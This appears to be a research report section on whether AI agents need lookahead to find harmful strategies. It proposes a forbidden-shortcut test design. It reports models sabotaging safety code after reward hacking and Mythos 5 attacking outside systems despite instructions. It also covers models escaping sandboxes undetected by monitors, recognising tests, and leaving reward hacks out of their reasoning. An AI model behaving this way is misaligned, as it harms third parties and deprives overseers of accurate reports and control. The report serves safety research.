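Harmful strategies can arise without lookahead. During training, an agent tries huge numbers of action sequences and learns to repeat those that earn reward, so the trained agent can repeat a harmful strategy without looking ahead. This is the strongest objection to judging an agent's risk by how it searches. But training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tried and was rewarded for, and the agent may still need lookahead to find a harmful strategy in an unfamiliar situation. In several security incidents in 2026, AI models acted against real outside systems in ways that looked partly like habit and partly like planning.

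### Training as a search

The invented planner from the discussion of discovery had 10 options at every step and could evaluate 4,096 end points. It found a six-step harmful plan only 0.4% of the time. An agent that doesn't plan, but takes random actions in a million training runs, would have a 63% chance of completing the six-step plan at least once, and would complete a four-step plan about 100 times. After each success, the learning algorithm makes the steps that led to the reward more likely. If this happens often enough, the agent learns to take the first step in the right situation, then the second, without working out where they lead.

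Someone who measured this agent's lookahead would find none, and might wrongly conclude that it couldn't carry out a six-step plan.

The training environment has to reward the strategy, though. If taking over another team's machines helps the agent only after release, training never reinforces it directly. One-step training such as MONA also makes this kind of learning less likely.

### Grandmaster-level chess without explicit search

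Chess shows how much a network can learn in training from another program's planning. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million online games. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce.

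The network scores each legal move in the current position, and the program plays the one with the highest score. It never explicitly works out the opponent's replies. Against people in fast online games, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

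Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela with and without their tree search. These ratings come from a tournament between programs, so they aren't comparable with the rating from games against people.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles without search | Puzzles with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela | 2418 | 2858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
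| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | none | 95.4% | none |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per legal move | none | 2711 | none | 99.8% |

The new network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. But search still added 440 to 478 rating points to the other two networks, enough for a network with search to score about 93% against the same network without it. Training had given these networks much, but not all, of the benefit of search.

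The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. In one game, a smaller, 9-million-parameter version could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and it rated both as certain wins. Because the network doesn't remember its earlier moves, it might start one winning plan and switch to another on the next turn. The researchers had to use Stockfish to help it choose consistently in such positions. An agent that relies on habit could similarly take many promising steps without completing any plan.

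Habit can also work in situations where search would have to go very deep. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break however long the game continues. A chess network found the only move that led to a draw and evaluated the position correctly.

### Is a network without a search program planning?

The absence of a search program doesn't prove the absence of lookahead. Carlsmith and a reviewer of his 2021 report on power-seeking disagreed about this, using the example of AlphaGo with and without its tree search. The reviewer thought AlphaGo plans only when it uses tree search, because it then simulates possible games and chooses better with more time. The network alone returns whatever move its training has built in, no matter how much time it has. The reviewer accepted that a network could in principle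 simulate games internally, but doubted a few layers would be enough for much planning.

Carlsmith used a looser definition, under which a system plans if it runs something like a simulation and the result helps determine what it does. A network could do that in one pass through its layers. He agreed that the reviewer's kind of planner is more dangerous in one respect, because it can change its behaviour by thinking, without new data, and so is more likely to surprise people.

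Later research supports Carlsmith on the narrower point, since Jenner and colleagues found lookahead inside Leela's network with its search switched off. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of puzzles, while networks with 2 or 4 layers and the same number of parameters solved 55% or less. This fits a network working out replies layer by layer, but extra layers could help in other ways, and Ruoss and colleagues didn't look for lookahead inside their networks.

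The disagreement affects what the chess results show about harmful strategies. The network is an example of hidden planning if it looks ahead internally, or of skilled behaviour without planning if it only recognises good moves. Either way, an evaluator who looked only for a search program or written reasoning would miss what makes it play well.

Carlsmith accepted that an agent could seek power by following rules of thumb learned in training, but thought it would more likely do so after noticing, while modelling the world, that power would help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take the first possibility more seriously. They argue that training selects rules of thumb because they are useful, so some may be dangerous for the same reason that a planner's strategies would be.

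### Power-seeking without optimal planning

Turner and colleagues' earlier theorems on power-seeking assumed perfect planners. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped that assumption and showed that a weaker property, *retargetability*, is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. Roughly, a decision-making process is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

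In their example from the game *Pac-Man*, the player can die to a ghost, reach an apple or reach a cherry. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. There are six possible orders. Death is best in two of them and survival in four, so an agent that picks the best outcome survives under most settings. But other ways of deciding have the same tendency:

- An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two thirds of the time.
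- An agent whose setting is a number from 1 to 6, and which dies only if the number is 1, survives under five of the six settings.
- An agent that always chooses death isn't retargetable, and has no such tendency.

The general result compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. Suppose that for every setting that favours A, one can rearrange the setting in n different ways that make the agent favour B instead, and that no two settings lead to the same rearrangement. Then

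number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A.

In the *Pac-Man* example, A is death, B is survival and n is 2. Survival counts as seeking power because it leaves the agent with more options. The proof does not require the agent to look ahead.

Something still has to connect actions with their outcomes. An agent that picks at random among five actions, only one of which keeps it alive, dies 80% of the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with turning a steering wheel at random, which is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A planner makes the connection by looking ahead, while a trained agent can learn it by trial and error, in which case the quality of the search in training matters.

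Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which an agent explores rooms full of traps and collects items. The learning algorithm DQN doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so rewarding items elsewhere can't train the agent to go there. Suppose a better algorithm can reach three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, and the first room contains a key. The agent stays in the first room if the key is worth more, but leaves to get the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be able to direct agents towards a wider range of outcomes, and that most settings will then produce agents that seek power in the real world.

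Like the earlier theorems, this one is about the number of possible settings, not which ones developers will choose, so Thorstad's objection to counting still applies. However, it does show that an agent can seek power even if it doesn't plan at the moment of choice.

### Harmful behaviour that training didn't reward

A habit may also spread beyond the behaviour that training rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. For example, when asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to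 sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

Training had rewarded cheating but not sabotage, so the model wasn't simply repeating rewarded actions when it committed sabotage. One explanation is that it had learned something more general, such as that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. The researchers tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly disappeared. If the model had only been copying rewarded actions, being told that cheating was acceptable should not have changed its other behaviour so much.

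This widens the objection, because an agent may try a harmful strategy that had never proved useful in its training or its own search. The evidence doesn't rule out lookahead, since the model also wrote out deceptive reasoning in some tests, and the researchers didn't measure how far ahead it looked.

### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, several AI models attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models had a task inside a simulated network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and used login details it had obtained from an outside company.

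The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident with the same model, in which internet access was deliberately enabled. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

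Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's incident in a simulation. They started just before the harmful step and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. With about four pieces of evidence, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet when allowed to continue with all 16, it attacked in every replay they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

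Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The models mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

### Habit or planning?

Some of this behaviour looks like habit. Anthropic replayed its own Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. It seems to have returned to what it was already doing.

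Other evidence suggests planning. Mythos 5 settled on its approach by about its 70th action and didn't publish the software until around its 1,400th. In between, it took hundreds of actions that were useful only for publishing, such as trying to register accounts, and it tried other methods when the first ones failed. This is instrumental behaviour as this report defines it. But the model could have recalled the overall approach from its training and then dealt with each obstacle as it came up, so the length of the effort doesn't show how far ahead it looked.

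The models also responded to harmless alternatives. In one of Anthropic's other incidents, a model began attacking outsiders after its intended target had shut down. When researchers replayed the run and offered a way to end the task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of losing the target. In another incident, a model tried eight times to give up, but the command didn't work. This behavior better fits an agent that pursues its task by whatever means are available but would rather stop than attack. A fixed habit of attacking would not explain it.

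The gap between what the models did and what they said when asked is harder to interpret. They could recognise the harm, so their behaviour didn't come from simple ignorance. They may not have considered the harm while working, or they may have considered it and given it little weight, much as Leela sometimes works out a winning line and then plays a safer move. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training on good behaviour may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

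None of these explanations requires a particular depth or breadth of search. AISI's replays began after the model had found its strategy, so they are better evidence about why the model continued with it than about how the model found it. Models may also consider harm without writing it down.

Anthropic looked for a cause in training but found no single one. In the training records, models explained away signs that a system was real, using biased reasoning similar to that in the incidents. This reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, so training probably didn't reward it directly. That is a reason to doubt that the models were just repeating a habit that had been rewarded before.

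### Where habits run out

The main reply to the objection is that habits work in situations like those in training, but new strategies may need search. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that planning is more flexible than rules of thumb tied to particular contexts, so they expect very capable systems to plan. They add that a network can learn to plan internally even when it is trained by trial and error.

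"New" has to mean more than "not seen before". The chess network played well in positions outside its training data, but the rules and the aim were always the same. An agent may not need search to find a harmful plan that combines familiar steps in a familiar kind of task, but it probably does to find one that depends on an unusual weakness in a new organisation.

Habit and lookahead can also work together. In the earlier model of discovery, even a narrow search usually finds the harmful plan when it has good suggestions, which training can supply. An agent with dangerous habits may therefore need only a little lookahead to adapt them to a new situation.

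Several kinds of evidence could help separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If the strategy is a habit | If the agent finds it by looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that the strategy no longer works | It tends to continue at first | It stops or changes course |
| The strategy needs a combination of steps unlike anything in training | It rarely appears | It can appear |
| The agent gets more time or computation to plan | Little changes | The strategy becomes more or less common |
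| Researchers change the agent's internal representation of a later step | The first step stays the same | The first step often changes |
| Researchers search the training records | They find similar behaviour that earned reward | They may find none |

No single row is decisive, because a network that looks ahead in one pass through its layers may not use extra time, and a habit that training has made very general can appear in situations that look new.

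The first row also depends on changing something the agent cares about. Most of the replays varied how clear it was that the target was real. An agent that plans carefully but doesn't care about harming strangers would continue the attack in those replays, just as an agent acting out of habit would. It would be more informative to show the agent that the attack can no longer help it finish its task and see whether it attacks anyway.

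## How could an agent's search profile be tested for risk?

A laboratory could give an agent many harmless simulated tasks, each with an official route and a forbidden shortcut. The laboratory would vary how many steps the shortcut takes, how much it initially sets the agent back and how obvious it is, then see which changes make the agent take it less often. Nobody appears to have run such a test, so the design below is a proposal. Its biggest weaknesses are that current models often identify tasks as possible tests, and that their written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what they compute.

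### What existing tests vary

The closest existing tasks are in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026). In one, an agent must keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. Across seven tasks and ten models, agents took this kind of shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. They varied whether an honest option existed, but not how long the shortcut was, and all the tasks were short.

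The closest method comes from *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which independently varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six features, such as a threat to replace the model, affected whether misbehaving would serve some goal. The other six, such as the date, did not. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well, so a tester can't assume that an agent took a shortcut because it worked out the benefits. Plan length was not among the 12 features.

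Two other studies compared agents with longer and shorter horizons. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) compared how models respond to threats such as deletion when more rounds of a task remain and when none do. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded almost identically in both cases. GPT-5's reaction to losing capabilities was statistically significant only when more rounds remained, which the study treats as partial evidence of instrumental reasoning. But the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16 in the last round, a change well within the margin of error. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that plan one step at a time with agents that plan the whole task first. It found no consistent difference in accuracy and did not measure harm.

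### The tasks

Suppose an agent has to finish some analyses but has too few computing credits. It can request more and wait, or take them from another team, which its instructions forbid. The test varies three things:

- **Length.** The credits arrive after 1, 2, 4 or 8 actions.
- **Initial cost.** The agent first has to spend 0, 10 or 40 of its own credits. The gain rises by the same amount, so the shortcut always leaves it 50 credits better off.
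- **Salience.** The first step is either in a short list of common commands or deep in a long manual. To check the difference, researchers separately ask the agent to list its options many times and count how often the step appears.

The steps before the gain should not produce anything that looks valuable, such as an administrator's password. Otherwise an agent that looks only two steps ahead might start an eight-step shortcut, and the researchers would overestimate how far ahead it looks.

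Longer shortcuts are also harder to carry out, so researchers should count the runs in which the agent starts the shortcut as well as those in which it finishes. They also need three control versions of each task:

1. The instructions tell the agent to take the shortcut. This shows whether it is able to. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking, used a similar control to confirm that its method could detect the behaviour.
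2. The instructions describe where the shortcut leads but still forbid it. If the agent now takes long shortcuts more often, it had been failing to find them. If not, it probably objects to them or gives little weight to distant results.
3. The shortcut no longer helps, and the agent can see this in advance. An agent that takes it anyway may be acting out of habit.

Even a harmless task needs a secure test environment. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's own systems. Researchers should therefore check that the task can be solved the intended way. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after its later incident with Mythos 5, AISI tightened its controls on internet access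 and began monitoring tests as they run.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers should write down their predictions before the first run. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes the agent takes a shortcut 20% of the time if nothing stops it from finding one. The comparison task has an obvious two-step shortcut with no initial loss, and each later column changes one thing about that task.

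| What shapes the agent's choice | Comparison task | Eight steps | Large initial cost | Obscure first step | Shortcut doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It looks at most four steps ahead | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| It considers few first steps | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| It usually stops searching at a large loss | 20% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| It acts out of habit | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% to 20% | 20% |

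The habit row has a range because the agent may need a familiar cue to set off the habit, and an obscure first step may not provide one.

An agent might also avoid shortcuts with large losses because it dislikes large losses. One-step shortcuts can distinguish this from loss pruning because the loss and the gain arrive together. An agent that stops searching at a loss still sees the gain, so the loss should not affect its choice, while an agent that dislikes large losses should avoid these shortcuts however many steps they take.

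The test combines every length with every cost and both levels of salience because real agents may have several limits at once. Changing one factor at a time from a single baseline can mislead. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found that the effects of other factors on an agent's misbehaviour depended on how strictly the baseline environment blocked bad actions.

### How many runs it would take

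Four lengths, three costs and two levels of salience make 24 conditions. With 100 runs each, that is 2,400 runs. If an agent takes the shortcut with probability p, the standard error of the measured rate over n runs is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

If an agent takes shortcuts in 5 of 100 runs, the measured rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points and is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. Researchers would need about 430 runs per condition, or more than 10,000 in total, to reliably distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate.

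Pooling conditions helps. To study length, for example, researchers can combine all the runs with the same length, whatever the cost and salience.

| What the researchers estimate | Runs | Standard error of a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| The rate in one condition | 100 | 2.2 points |
| The rate at one length | 600 | 0.9 points |
| The rate at one cost | 800 | 0.8 points |
| The rate at one level of salience | 1,200 | 0.6 points |

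With a 5% base rate, 2,400 runs would easily reveal a strict depth limit, because the agent would take none of the eight-step shortcuts instead of the expected 30 or so. But 2,400 runs would be too few to distinguish loss pruning from a dislike of costs. If pruning cuts the rate from 5% to 1.25% for longer shortcuts and has no effect on one-step shortcuts, the difference is 3.75 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so this comparison would need roughly three times as many runs.

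All these figures assume that runs are independent, but runs on the same task tend to turn out alike. In the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. It would be better to run ten different tasks ten times each in every condition than to run one task 100 times. Researchers can then fit a logistic regression like the one in *Propensity Inference*:

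log odds of taking the shortcut = task's baseline + effect of length + effect of cost + effect of salience.

The baseline accounts for differences between tasks. In odds, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large an effect as a rise from 33% to 50%, since each roughly doubles the odds. Each length should have its own effect, because a depth limit would produce a sudden drop instead of a steady decline. Researchers would need further terms for combinations, such as cost and length, to test the prediction about one-step shortcuts.

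The agent may never take the shortcut during a test. If it takes the shortcut in 0.5% of runs on average, there is a 61% chance of seeing no cases in 100 runs. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues typically saw none in their first attempts and had to change their environments until some appeared. Such changes can bias a test. If researchers keep adjusting the two-step version until the agent takes the shortcut, and only then create an eight-step version, the rate may be lower in the second version just because they didn't adjust it. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

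Researchers could choose the tasks for the proposed test before recording their predictions. They should also set one task aside to see whether the pattern from the others holds there. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) did this by registering its predictions for a sixth environment before running it.

### Recording what the agent did

The simulated system should record directly whether credits moved without approval. Language models that judge transcripts make mistakes, and these matter when real cases are rare. People checked 51 cases that the judge in *SysAdmin* had flagged as power-seeking and rejected 11.

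A monitor can also miss cases, and may miss more at some lengths than at others. In December 2026, AISI published a test in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape from the least protected sandbox, it succeeded without an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. If the proposed test relied on such a monitor, it could undercount shorter shortcuts and make the agent appear to prefer longer ones.

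### Measuring the search itself

The rates show which shortcuts an agent takes, but not how it found them. Researchers can combine four kinds of evidence about that.

Text trees show whether the agent wrote about the shortcut and how many steps ahead it traced the shortcut. The trees must be extracted accurately at the depths being tested. In the four-in-a-row study, the judge found 97% of the first moves that a person had marked, but only 84% of those four plies deep. Chen and colleagues also left out turns in which the chosen move was missing from the tree. That was reasonable for comparing backup rules, but a risk test should examine those turns, because an agent that takes a shortcut it never wrote about may have planned it without writing the plan down.

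**Deletion tests** show whether the agent's written steps affected its choice. Researchers should remove the later steps and any verdict based on them. If the agent still starts the shortcut just as often, its choice probably didn't depend on the removed text.

Researchers can use probes to look for later steps in the agent's activations before it takes the first one. They then need to change those activations and see whether the first step changes too. This requires access to the model's internals, which its developer has.

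**Reasoning effort** can be set to several levels, including none where the model allows it. If a depth limit keeps the agent from finding long shortcuts, more effort should let it find longer ones. If a breadth limit is responsible, more effort should mainly add obscure ones. A habit should change little. Extra effort can increase breadth and depth together, however. Researchers could also have the agent plan either one step at a time or the whole task in advance, as in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*

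The methods are most informative when their results differ. Suppose an agent writes out all eight steps of a shortcut, but deleting steps two to eight doesn't change what it does. Its written depth is eight, yet the text gives no evidence that it needed to look past the first step. If the agent instead writes nothing about the shortcut, but changing its internal representation of a later step stops it from taking the first, that would be evidence of silent planning.

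### Checking the method on known agents

Before testing a real agent, researchers should try the analysis on simple programs with known search profiles. One program could look four steps ahead, another could consider only three first actions, a third could stop exploring any path that reaches a large loss, and a fourth could repeat a fixed sequence. They run each program through all 24 conditions and fit the same models they plan to use on the real agent. If the analysis classifies the third program as depth-limited, they need to change the tasks or collect more runs.

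The researchers should also include programs with two limits, and programs that overvalue credits or passwords. Some of these will probably produce the same pattern of choices as others. In that case, they should report every profile that fits instead of picking the best one.

Besides giving the correct label, the method has to estimate the numbers accurately, and the model has to predict new results. For example, researchers could fit the model to shortcuts of 1, 2 and 8 steps and use it to predict how often the program takes shortcuts of 4 steps. They should also run these tests at the low rates expected from real agents, because a method that works when a program takes half the shortcuts may fail when it takes 2% of them.

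### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Researchers therefore can't just discard the runs in which a model raises the possibility. At that rate, a test of 2,400 runs would be left with about 96, or four per condition.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently as a result. Anthropic uses a narrower measure that counts cases where awareness of a test appears to shape a concrete choice, based on tools that read the model's internal state. It found such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic said little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

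A model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or misbehave because it thinks nobody real can be hurt. In replays of the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

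An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could also be mistaken for a depth limit, because an eight-step shortcut may look more artificial than a one-step one. Suppose an agent never takes a shortcut when it suspects a test and takes one 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 20% of the one-step tasks and 80% of the eight-step tasks, it will take the shortcut in 8% and 2% of them, respectively, even though it can look equally far ahead in both. Researchers should measure suspicion in every condition and redesign the tasks until it is about the same at all lengths. Ordinary, low-stakes tasks like those of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues may arouse less suspicion.

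### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

Training can make a model mention shortcuts less often even though it still takes them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. A small training run, not part of any production model, put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

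This could badly mislead someone who reads only the text. As a rough calculation, if the number of shortcuts rises from 100 to 126, and the unmentioned share rises as it did in Google's run, the number mentioned falls from about 89 to 80. The reader would see a drop of about 10%, even though the agent took 26% more shortcuts. Researchers should therefore find out whether training penalised the agent's reasoning, and compare the text with the system's record of what happened.

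Models may leave things out for other reasons. AISI found that recent models are better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Its tests don't show how often models do this without instructions. GPT-6 Astra could also solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested before it. These times estimate difficulty, not how many steps ahead the model looks, but they weaken the assumption that a long plan has to appear in writing. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that some properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming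 harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the findings.

Testing is harder for outside researchers because many companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning. A summary may keep the chosen plan and leave out the rejected ones, which would make a broad search look narrow. A laboratory testing its own model can use the full reasoning, and could give outside evaluators access to it.

### Search spread over several agents

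A team of agents can find a shortcut that none of its members planned. In an invented example, three agents each look only two steps ahead. The first looks for unused accounts and writes a password in the team's shared notes. The second, trying to speed up a job, discovers that the password opens the scheduling system and writes that down. The third uses the system to take another team's credits, which completes a six-step shortcut.

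Teams can also search more broadly than single agents. If one agent considers an obscure first step in 5% of runs, at least one of 20 independent agents will consider it 64% of the time. Copies of the same model tend to produce similar ideas, so the real figure would probably be lower. Whether the team then takes the shortcut depends on how it chooses among suggestions.

To test this, researchers could run the 24 conditions with a single agent and with a team that shares the same total computing budget. They would build one search tree from all the agents' reasoning, messages and shared files, joining two branches wherever one agent used something another had written. They could then delete a single message, such as the note with the password, and replay the run from that point. If the team takes the shortcut less often without the message, the message was part of its search.

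Replays of a team can differ widely by chance, so researchers would also need to replay each run several times with every message left in place. Running a 20-agent team 100 times produces 2,000 records of reasoning but only 100 independent results, so the standard error for a 5% rate is still 2.2 percentage points.
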